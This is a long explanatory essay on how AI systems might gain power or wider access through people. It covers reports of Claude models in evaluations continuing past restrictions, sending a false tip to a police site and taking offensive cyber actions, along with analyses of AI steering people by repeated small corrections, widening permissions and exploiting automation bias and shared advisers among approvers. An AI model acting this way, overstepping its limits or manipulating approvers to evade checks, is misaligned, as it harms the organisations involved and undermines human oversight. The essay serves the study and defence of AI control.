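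In October 2026, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model met a restriction and carried on. In July, one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable.

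Anthropic described the effects as minimal. It had also examined earlier incidents from 2026 in which Claude took offensive actions against real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic called these actions misaligned but narrow, because the models kept trying to solve the assigned exercise and never tried to coordinate with other agents or hid what they had done. Anthropic was judging its own product, but no public information contradicts its judgement.

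These agents gained nothing that lasted. The maintainer refused the code, the strangers did not pay and the police ignored the tip. The cases are therefore evidence that agents can reach outsiders whom nobody meant them to reach, but only weak evidence that they can profit from it. They are more useful as evidence about detection. The spam's victims knew at once that something was wrong, and their complaints exposed it within days. The false tip went unnoticed for two months, long enough for a system that doubled its resources every month to quadruple them.

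Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, including those in which nothing had gone wrong. This resembles the shared alarm in the doubling example. A company can do this to its own models in a day, but no one can cut off internet access for every copy of a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are free to download.

### Friction and rising capability

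The law treats an AI as property, so however capable it is, it cannot own a shop, sign a lease or hold a bank account in its own name. *A business with nobody at the desk*, on the anonymous site Running Unattended, describes an AI-run company whose human founder had to set up the accounts before stepping back. Every business in the table also had a human owner.

Legal personhood is therefore a firm barrier only while no human will lend an AI their name. So far, willing people have been easy to find, since some do it out of curiosity or in the hope of profit. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* supposes that AIs could recruit allies to hold property for them, which might then look to the authorities like any other private property. The ally would still be liable for debts and crimes, and would have power over the AI because they could keep the money and it could not sue.

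Identity checks can stop even a capable AI because they verify who an applicant is, not how skilled they are. In Andon Labs' test, Claude Fable 5.2 couldn't get past a sign-up form because it refused to enter a false date of birth. But a form that takes an applicant's word relies on their honesty, and a more capable system is not necessarily more honest. An AI would find it much harder to satisfy a bank that insists on meeting the owner in person.

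Payment holds give victims time to complain before the money moves. A system that plans better can allow for this delay but cannot shorten it. Physical work causes similar delays. The café passed a Swedish labour inspection, Lichtenberg reports, but the inspectors and baristas worked at human speed. Petersson thinks AI could already run a vending machine company without people, and could run a company like Walmart in about two years and one in health care in about five. He attributes the differences to regulation and physical unpredictability rather than intelligence. He sells the idea that AI can run companies, so his dates may be optimistic.

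How much competition limits an AI's earnings depends on how far ahead of other systems it is. If one AI could write software or trade shares far better than anyone else, it might earn a great deal before rivals caught up. But anyone can rent the models in these tests, so if one of them can do a job cheaply, many others can offer it at the same price. On its second day, the AI behind Running Unattended, which was selling a guide to running AI agents, found another agent selling nearly the same product. The rival had been in business for about 200 days, and its site still showed no revenue.

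Slow adoption becomes less of an obstacle as systems improve, because managers hand over more work to a system that makes fewer mistakes. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for outside companies that want to let agents run their operations. These companies may give agents an established business with customers, which the agents in the experiments lacked. An AI that takes over such a business doesn't have to build one from 1,000 dollars.

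The agents' own incompetence is the obstacle most likely to disappear. Luna forgot its attendance policy, Mona forgot what it had ordered, and the first office shop gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Better models and tools removed many such mistakes within months, between the two phases of Project Vend. A business that ends each cycle with 82% of the money it started with shrinks, so raising that figure to slightly above 100% would make it grow. The growth would not be fast, since a millionfold increase at 10% a month takes about 12 years.

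METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reached a related conclusion about a more serious danger. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered a pilot study of misalignment risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's own risk report, which treats misalignment as one of three threats, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July.

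METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good aims. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one, and after seeing material withheld from the public version, it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. The review concerned catastrophic harm rather than the ability to run a business profitably, but both it and the business tests suggest that much of people's current protection comes from limits on the models' capabilities, which developers are working hard to remove.

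Even without that limit, AI systems would still depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, uses the term "self-sustaining AI" for systems that control enough factories, mines and robots to keep increasing their own numbers without human labour. She thinks this could happen by 2036. Clark summarises a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years and gives 50 years as his middle estimate.

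Lee's main reason is tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but textbooks leave out. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and manuals behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this know-how because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently general system could learn it by experiment, as people once did. Both would watch the same evidence over the next few years, above all how many humanoid robots companies build and how well they work.

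An AI could become powerful long before it could sustain itself, just as the leaders of the PCC, a Brazilian prison gang, became powerful while they depended on guards for their meals. But as long as the AI needs people to run power stations and chip factories, those people can refuse, which would harm it more than freezing any of its bank accounts.

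## How far ahead anyone can steer other people

As long as an AI needs people to run power stations, sign leases or connect databases, its plans depend on what those people will do, perhaps months later. In some physical systems, tiny errors grow so fast that even a perfect reasoner could not forecast far ahead. Some sceptics think human affairs are similar, so extra intelligence would be of little help in manipulating people over a long period. If they are right, the choice premise of the any-channel argument fails for plans that need foresight.

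### Chaos and the prediction horizon

A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose a measurement is wrong by δ at the start, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ. The forecast then lasts for a time

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. This time is the *prediction horizon*. Better measurement extends it only slowly, because the precision is inside a logarithm.

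A simple example is the imagined pinball game in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), where a ball bounces without friction between three round discs, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm from the others. If the ball's path shifts sideways by a tiny distance *d*, it hits the curved edge at a slightly different angle, and the rebound doubles that difference in angle. When the ball reaches the next disc, it is off by at least (2 × 5/2) × *d*, or five times the original shift.

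If the error starts at the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than a disc's radius, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it. Someone who could place the ball only to within a ten-thousandth of a millimetre would lose track of it after seven or eight bounces. Atomic precision is a thousand times better but adds only about four bounces (ln 1,000 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 4.3). Precision much beyond that doesn't help, because in quantum mechanics a more exact position makes the ball's speed less certain.

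Simulations of the atmosphere can predict the weather about 10 days ahead. Beyond that, they do worse than historical averages for the same place, according to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023).

### The case against long-range manipulation

Heninger and Johnson think that some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable in the same way, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over anyone. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, applies the idea to an extreme story. An AI in a box makes a remark that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending in factories that build deadly nanomachines. AI Impacts calls such a plan ridiculous because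 some step in the chain is bound to be chaotic. It adds that few people's worries about AI depend on this story.

A more plausible plan would be to simulate the purchasing clerk, try thousands of remarks on the simulation and use the one that worked best. But single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and errors in simulating them typically grow within a second. Where her brain is chaotic, even a perfect copy would soon be thinking something else. This is a good objection to choosing words for their exact effect, but a weaker one to using a rough model of her, because the copy may still dislike late deliveries as she does, even after its thoughts have diverged from hers.

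*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) makes a broader argument that does not depend on brains. Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at many tasks that can be judged on completion, such as designing a bridge or writing a program. But running a company or a country takes strategies that play out over years among many people. They expect better information processing to bring diminishing returns there, until past a certain horizon a sophisticated forecaster does no better than someone with a few rules of thumb.

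Barak and Edelman compare two firms to see whether an AI with long-term aims could dominate. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other has AI in every role, including chief executive. The human's advisers can explain how each decision should improve something measurable, such as market share. The AI chief executive might follow a strategy that nobody could evaluate until it had worked, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies succeed outside games, and doubt that a sensible board of directors would trust one blindly.

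They also cite test scores from the Swedish army. Men who became doctors averaged 7.4, while those who ran companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and mayors 6.2, although the executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. They argue that leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers if fast and accurate thinking were the key to leadership. AI Impacts replies that companies may be trading some intelligence for other qualities, such as charisma, which would produce the same figures even if intelligence were very useful to a chief executive. The differences among Swedish men are also a poor guide to a system far outside the human range.

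### Correcting instead of predicting

Professional pinball players score far more than beginners, even though no one can predict the ball. They catch it on a flipper, send it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers, and keep it away from the discs. Heninger describes this and concludes that skill pays off mainly in the predictable parts of the table. His critics reply that the score is what matters, and that chaos does little to limit it if a skilled player can stay in the predictable parts. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes intelligence as acting to steer events in an intended direction, rather than just forecasting them.

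Feedback greatly reduces the precision that steering requires. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after each bounce. Errors grow fivefold by the next disc, so she could keep the ball within 2 cm of its intended path there by placing it to within about 4 mm. To be as accurate after 12 bounces with a single launch, she would need atomic precision, about 40 million times finer. Someone balancing a broom on her palm can't predict which way it will lean in ten seconds, but she can keep it upright for minutes by moving her hand whenever it tilts.

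A planner can also collect things that are useful whatever happens. An AI that can't foresee which of a company's managers will matter in two years still knows that money, a good reputation and several contacts will probably help. Some plans also depend only on average results, so the planner doesn't have to predict each event. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but after 10,000 one-euro bets on red at a wheel with a single zero, it has a better than 99% chance of being ahead.

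Human history counts against the strongest version of the chaos argument, which says that nobody can carry out a long plan without predicting chaotic systems. People build railways and run companies for decades. In 1961 no one could have predicted the next eight years of American politics and engineering, but the United States still landed people on the Moon in 1969. Managers revised the programme as problems arose, and engineers scheduled course corrections for each flight because they knew the first burn would not be exact.

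Barak and Edelman make a more modest claim, which survives this objection. They accept that people can run large projects and assume that an AI could form and pursue long-term plans. They deny only that it would be much better at this than people with AI tools. To show that, they would need evidence that people already exploit most of what is predictable in human affairs, and nobody has established this. AI Impacts thinks people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, so it doubts that humans with narrower AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay adds that an AI would need only one long-range strategy that gave it a large advantage.

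Feedback also changes where intelligence helps. A system that corrects its course every day doesn't need to predict a year ahead, but it benefits from reading each result accurately and choosing the next step well. Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at short-range tasks like these. A chess program likewise can't foresee its opponent's thirtieth move, but it reliably reaches positions from which it can win.

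### What feedback requires of a channel

A system can correct its course only if it can use its channel repeatedly and see some of the results. The clerk's AI can do both if she reports back to it. A system that answers one question and then loses all memory of it can't correct its course, however long its answer is.

The corrections also have to arrive faster than the errors grow. If errors double every week, a system that gets feedback weekly has to undo one doubling at a time, while one that gets feedback every 13 weeks has to undo an error that has grown about 8,000-fold. A correction must also be strong enough to change the outcome. If the finance director cancels a project, an AI whose messages only the clerk can read may learn of it the same day and still be unable to do anything about it.

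Operators can therefore limit steering without shortening any answers, by starting every conversation afresh and not telling the system what happened. This protection makes the system less useful, since an adviser that never learns which suppliers delivered on time will give worse advice about suppliers. It is also incomplete if the system can read the news, or if one user mentions what another user did.

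Plans that rely on correction are more likely to be discovered than plans that rely on foresight. If each correction has a 1% chance of making someone suspicious, a plan with 200 corrections has only about a 13% chance of going unnoticed. The single remark in AI Impacts' story would give people almost nothing to notice, but it would not work.

### Are societies chaotic?

Probably nobody can say whether a country or a company is chaotic in the technical sense. To show that a system is chaotic, researchers need equations for it, or enough clean data to watch nearby states separate, and they have neither for countries or companies. Barak and Edelman use the term loosely and say in a footnote that they don't mean to imply every formal requirement. AI Impacts thinks markets are probably chaotic to some extent, but suggests it is more accurate to say that traders look for patterns and act on them,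 which tends to remove the patterns. Even with recordings of the brain's electrical activity, researchers can seldom distinguish chaos from noise.

How much chaos limits prediction also depends on the time scale. The slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but AI Impacts estimates that errors in predicting it take at least about 100,000 years to grow appreciably, so chaos there does not restrict forecasts on any time scale that matters to people. Much of social life is designed to damp small disturbances. City planners try to keep traffic flowing smoothly, and employers pay clerks on the same day each month regardless of anyone's mood.

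Making data about a chaotic system a thousand times better extends how far ahead it can be predicted by only a fixed and often small amount, whereas the right data or a better theory might allow much longer predictions of a system that is merely complicated. An AI that talks to a billion people has far more data about them than any social scientist has had, so some of the limits researchers have measured may not apply to it.

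### Measured limits

In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict how American children and their households were faring when the children were 15. The teams had nearly 13,000 pieces of information on each of more than 4,000 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about 5% of the variation in four other outcomes, including eviction. They did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

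So sophisticated methods added little, at least with that data and that six-year gap. But survey answers leave out most of what happens in a family, and the teams could not influence the families. An adviser that spoke to the same parents every evening would learn that one of them had lost a job the day it happened, and could influence what they did next.

The Music Lab experiment (2006) came closer to measuring unpredictability that no data could remove. Salganik, Dodds and Watts let about 14,000 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They randomly assigned some participants to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. One song finished first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but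 almost anything could happen to the rest. Since all the worlds started the same, the differences must have come from early downloads that later visitors copied.

In a follow-up experiment, Salganik and Watts reversed the counts, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real, though the very best songs recovered in the long run. Someone who could not have predicted a hit could therefore have produced one by controlling what listeners saw, but that requires much more access than posting a comment about a song.

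Studies of social media also suggest that watching how a post spreads helps more than planning ahead. Martin and colleagues (2016) had extensive data on Twitter users, their posts and their past success, but their best model explained less than half of the variation in how widely posts spread. Cheng and colleagues (2014) waited until a Facebook photo had been shared five times, then predicted whether its shares would double. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and their accuracy improved as they watched more of the spread. An AI that posted a hundred messages and followed up on the few that took off would need much less foresight than one that had to predict which message would spread.

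### AI against expert forecasters

In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, as well as persuasion. They argue that forecasts of events such as elections have a large unavoidable error, and that skilled people, especially in teams, are already close to the limit of accuracy. They admit that it is unclear how much allowance to make for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration. A forecaster is poorly calibrated if, for example, the events they call 70% likely happen more or less often than 70% of the time.

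The best-known test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who rated everything 50% likely would score 50. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in autumn 2026 superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. General-purpose language models with no special tuning scored just over 61.

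The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that superforecasters still led every model. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which more often concern one-off events.

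The comparison has two weaknesses. The first is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it says the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who made their forecasts two years ago. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute accepts the point and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The second weakness is that on market questions, a system may copy the market price instead of making its own judgement. *The copier line*, an analysis of the scoring, explains that ForecastBench also uses that price to rate a question's difficulty, by how far the price was from the outcome. It also points out that the superforecasters' 57 market questions count for as much in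 their overall score as their 521 other questions.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the first weakness by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time and hiding the people's answers. Each season it compares a team of 10 professional forecasters with a team of the 10 best bots. A negative score means that the bots did worse:

| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
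|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the latest results, published on 1 December 2026, the professionals' lead over the bots was so small that chance could easily explain it (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. In the spring round, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often had larger margins on the questions they won (Metaculus).

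On 20 August, a bot led the Metaculus Cup, the forecasting platform's open competition, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026) reported these standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and withdrew an earlier judgement that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He works with a company that makes one of the bots.

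Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction holds so far, because AI has caught up with trained forecasters but has not clearly passed them. The test is only a rough one, since the questions cover sport, business and science as well as geopolitics. The results give less support to the idea that human skill is close to the limit. If it is, the bots should stall at about the level they have reached, and the tiny change between spring and summer is consistent with that. But a system on its way to passing the professionals would also have to match them first. One or two more seasons should help to show whether the bots have stalled or are still improving.

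Parity with superforecasters matters even if AI never surpasses them. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*), while an AI can answer many questions cheaply and at once. But these scores are far from perfect. A plan that relied on ten independent events, each with a 69% chance of going as expected, would work about 2% of the time. A careful planner would choose steps that were easier to predict. If each of the ten had a 95% chance, the plan would work about 60% of the time.

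Steering also requires conditional forecasts, unlike the ones in these tournaments. The clerk's AI would need to predict whether her manager would connect it to the database if it recommended a certain supplier. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts he consulted in November 2026 thought AI systems were still worse at them than top superforecasters.

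Even a correct conditional forecast may not reveal what causes what. In Alexander's example, a bad economy might help the Democrats win an election and then continue under them, so their victory would predict a bad economy without causing it. Likewise, an AI might notice that managers who receive long reports from it tend to widen its access, but only because the managers keenest on the AI had asked for long reports. A system with many users could test whether length matters by sending similar managers reports of different lengths and comparing the results, so feedback can make up for weak causal forecasting too.

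### Which plans the limit rules out

Nobody can plausibly send one message today and bring about a particular event years later through a long chain of people who neither know nor care about the goal. Errors in predicting what these people will do grow at each link, and no amount of thought beforehand can remove them. This rules out a single remark that leads to nanofactories, as well as less fanciful plans, such as giving a clerk a hint meant to make a particular stranger a minister in ten years.

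The limit does little to prevent effects that come soon. To get the clerk to type a password this afternoon, the AI has to predict only one conversation, and it can respond to whatever she writes. The limit also doesn't prevent large effects that the sender doesn't need to control in detail. A one-word answer that started a war could change a continent, though no one could predict who would govern it afterwards.

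A single message can have a distant and fairly exact effect if whoever or whatever receives it keeps adjusting to reach the goal. Öcalan did not have to foresee which mountain positions the PKK's fighters would leave first, because his commanders worked that out as they went along. A program can do the same job without the sender having to rely on loyalty, since it can check conditions daily and respond long after its author has lost contact. Code that others run is therefore an exception to the rule that steering requires continued use of the channel.

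Any system that people consult regularly and tell about the results could still, in principle, make many small corrections over a long period. An AI that wanted wider access could aim for whichever permission looked easiest to get that month and try something else if a manager refused. It would not have to know months in advance what it would end up controlling. People who want to stop it can adapt in the same way, by waiting, looking at what has changed and taking a permission back.

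## Separation of duties and approval by several people

An AI that steers by small corrections needs somebody to act for it at each step. If any one of many people can do this, the AI only has to persuade the most persuadable of them. Organisations that handle money or weapons have long faced the same problem with dishonest or gullible staff, so they require several people to take part in any action that could do serious damage.

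*Separation of duties* means dividing a sensitive action among several people so that none can complete it alone. Under *dual control*, two people have to carry out the same step together. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 guide to computer security by Saltzer and Schroeder, recommends locks that need two keys held by different people, so that deceiving one of them is not enough. Its examples are a bank's safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. It also recommends least privilege, which means granting each person or program only the access it needs, to limit the damage any one of them can do.

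The two-person rule for US nuclear weapons requires each person to know the procedure well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

Accountants divided duties long before there were computers. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that commercial software should enforce this division. Military security mainly protected secrets, but businesses usually care more about keeping accurate records. *Commercial Security* explains that a business can also check its records by counting its stock and money.

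### One payment

Suppose the purchasing clerk wants to buy shelving for 40,000 dollars, far above the 5,000 she can approve alone. She enters a request. Her manager, who knows whether the department needs shelves and can afford them, approves it. A warehouse worker counts the shelves when they arrive. A payments officer compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice, checks the supplier's bank details against the ones on file, and releases the money. At the end of the month, an accountant who took no part in the purchase compares the bank statement with the company's books, and the shelves with the stock list. This check, called *reconciliation*, comes too late to stop a bad payment but should reveal it within weeks.

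If the clerk's AI wanted the company to pay for shelves that did not exist, persuading her would only get it as far as a request. Her colleagues don't read its messages, and they separately check the budget, the delivery and the bank details on file. The warehouse worker would see that there were no shelves in the lorry, however persuasive the AI's messages were. These checks protect the company better than asking three people to judge the same document, because most of the facts don't come from the AI.

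The procedure does much less to prevent slanted advice. If the AI favors one real shelving firm over another and that firm delivers what the company ordered, the payment will pass every check. The manager could compare prices himself, but if he signs whatever the clerk drafts, he has only formal authority over the choice.

### Three approvers

Suppose a bad request fools each of three approvers 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If any one of them can grant the request, the chance that it is approved is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If all three must agree, the chance is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

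Now suppose that in 5% of cases all three rely on the same misleading source, which fools them all. In the other 95%, their mistakes are independent as before. The chance that all three approve is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%

This is about 50 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shared source. Either halving each approver's own error rate or adding seven more approvers would lower the figure only to 5.0%. Halving the number of cases with a shared source would lower it to 2.6%.

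Approvers can also rely on one another. Suppose each misses 10% of bad requests when checking properly, but the second and third check properly only half the time because they trust the signatures already on the form. Those two will each pass 55% of the bad requests that reach them. The chance that a bad request gets all three signatures is then 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 3%, even though no single deception has fooled all three.

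The result also depends on the first assumption, that each approver is right 90% of the time. If an adviser could fool each of them 90% of the time, it would fool all three 73% of the time. Requiring more signatures gives little protection against a system that can persuade almost anyone, unless some approvers check facts that the system does not supply.

### Fraud by one person and by several

The best data on what happens when employees work together against their employer come from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). Fraud examiners each described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The 2,402 usable answers came from 143 countries and territories.

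| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $696,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $1,490,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $2,798,000 |

Nearly half the cases involved two or more people, so needing an accomplice doesn't always prevent fraud. But the figures can't show how often separation of duties fails, since they leave out thefts that a colleague stopped by refusing to sign and thefts that nobody attempted because a colleague would have had to agree.

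ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get past controls together. Other possible reasons are that a large theft may need more people and that losses rise with rank. The median loss was 475,000 dollars when the main culprit was an owner or executive and 50,000 when it was an ordinary employee. The examiners identified the main weakness as a lack of controls in 33% of cases, someone overriding controls in 19%, and managers failing to review the work in 18%. Many of these organisations may therefore never have had a working separation of duties.

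One clear advantage of involving more people is that more of them can report what they saw. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. But 56% of the victims recovered nothing, and the typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, which is a long time if an AI keeps using its access to gain more.

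A dishonest manager has to find colleagues who will risk their jobs, and perhaps prison, for a share of the money. An AI adviser that misleads honest approvers doesn't need accomplices, which makes its task easier in one way. But honest people will usually raise the alarm once they realise what has happened, while accomplices have good reason to keep quiet. How easily an AI could mislead honest approvers depends on how carefully they check.

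### How carefully people check

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. According to the literature review in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), decades of research have found that people monitor a machine less closely when it is usually right.

In their own experiment, 36 people with some programming experience supervised an AI agent as it wrote short programs. A third of the programs contained an error that the automatic tests did not catch. For example, one program meant to total a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such errors. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed an error.

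In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but in 23 cases the extra checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again, which would not reveal a missing refund. Beginners fixed 17% of the errors and advanced programmers 57%, which supports the nuclear rule's requirement that both people understand the procedure. After participants saw how their first three programs had done, the share of errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The feedback may have helped, but they had also had more practice by then.

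A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a program visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this result is only suggestive.

Better displays don't necessarily make people more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that stated a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

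Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of routine approval. Each of 1,053 paid testers of the company's programming agent received one clearly dangerous command among the agent's ordinary requests for permission, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most human approvals with an automated check, so it benefits if human reviewers look bad. The testers also had no files of their own at risk. But even if people refused three times as often in their own work, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

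If each reviewer catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands, three reviewers would all approve such a command 64% of the time (0.864³), even if their errors were perfectly independent. It would take 16 reviewers to bring that figure below 10%. The 10% error rate in the three-approver example is therefore a reasonable goal for people who handle a few important decisions, but far too optimistic for people who click through hundreds of requests.

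People without a software background do better in some respects, at least in a simulation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who decided on every action approved these seven 40% of the time. The rate falls to 32% if we exclude a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most users would probably welcome.

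Yan also tested two ways of asking people for approval less often. When an AI model screened the actions first and referred only the doubtful ones to people, they approved 46% of the seven overreaching actions. When people wrote their own rules in advance, they mostly chose "ask me", and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This group saw only the actions their rules had left open, so the comparison is not exact. Participants reported a high degree of control under all three designs.

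High approval rates are easy to misread. Users of Anthropic's agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command, but most of those commands are probably harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software workers, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Anthropic's agent presents. Some of these rejections will be matters of taste, but they show that people do reject proposals when the decision is large enough to think about and they can understand what it means.

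### When approvers share an adviser

Suppose the clerk uses an AI service to draft the request, and the manager and the payments officer each ask the same service whether it looks right. The form will carry three signatures, but all three may depend on one system's judgement. The AI can then influence all three people without anyone having given it wider access, and the company's records will still show that duties were separate.

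Using models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. One likely reason for the models' similarity is that they were trained on much the same text. These models date from about 2024, and the correlation may be higher or lower for newer ones.

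*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) turned such correlations into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. For nine AI models with a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, when independent judges would have been expected to fail together on fewer than one item in the whole test. By the same formula, Spiro's three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

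People who never consult an AI also make the same mistakes. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) points out that people who decide separately tend to use similar information and process it in similar ways. How much a shared AI adviser worsens this problem depends on whether people adopt its errors. Spiro looked for such an effect in public Metaculus forecasts from before and after the launch of ChatGPT and found no clear sign of it. But the test had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also covered unusually skilled forecasters in the first months after the launch, when far fewer people used AI than do now.

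Help from an AI can even make people's errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people diagnosed cancer cases, some of them with AI assistance for the first 15 cases and none for the next 15. In those last 15 cases, majority decisions by groups of three previously assisted people were right 95.8% of the time, compared with 87.4% for groups of people who had never had assistance. The previously assisted groups fell 2.6 percentage points short of what independent judges of equal skill would have achieved, while the never-assisted groups fell 5.2 points short. But the previously assisted people had learned from the AI and were now working without it, a very different situation from three approvers asking an AI about the same payment.

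An approver who writes down a judgement before seeing the AI's advice can preserve a separate piece of evidence, as *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) explains, but may lack knowledge that the advice would have supplied. An organisation can get both the evidence and the knowledge by recording this first judgement and then letting the approver revise it after seeing the advice. The difference between the two judgements would show how much the AI had influenced the decision.

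A check can also look independent when it isn't. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so it was partly repeating the doctor's conclusion. In real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. The warehouse worker's count is a better check because nothing the clerk or her AI writes affects how many shelves are on the lorry.

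### Decisions that need no second signature

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns already slow the adoption of AI wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They looked at about 50 kinds of software that help make decisions about people, such as by predicting crime or insurance risks, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Regulators also have to approve medical devices. This is good evidence that institutions are slow to adopt new systems officially, but weaker evidence that their staff are slow to take advice from AI, because a loan officer can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without official adoption and without any regulator knowing.

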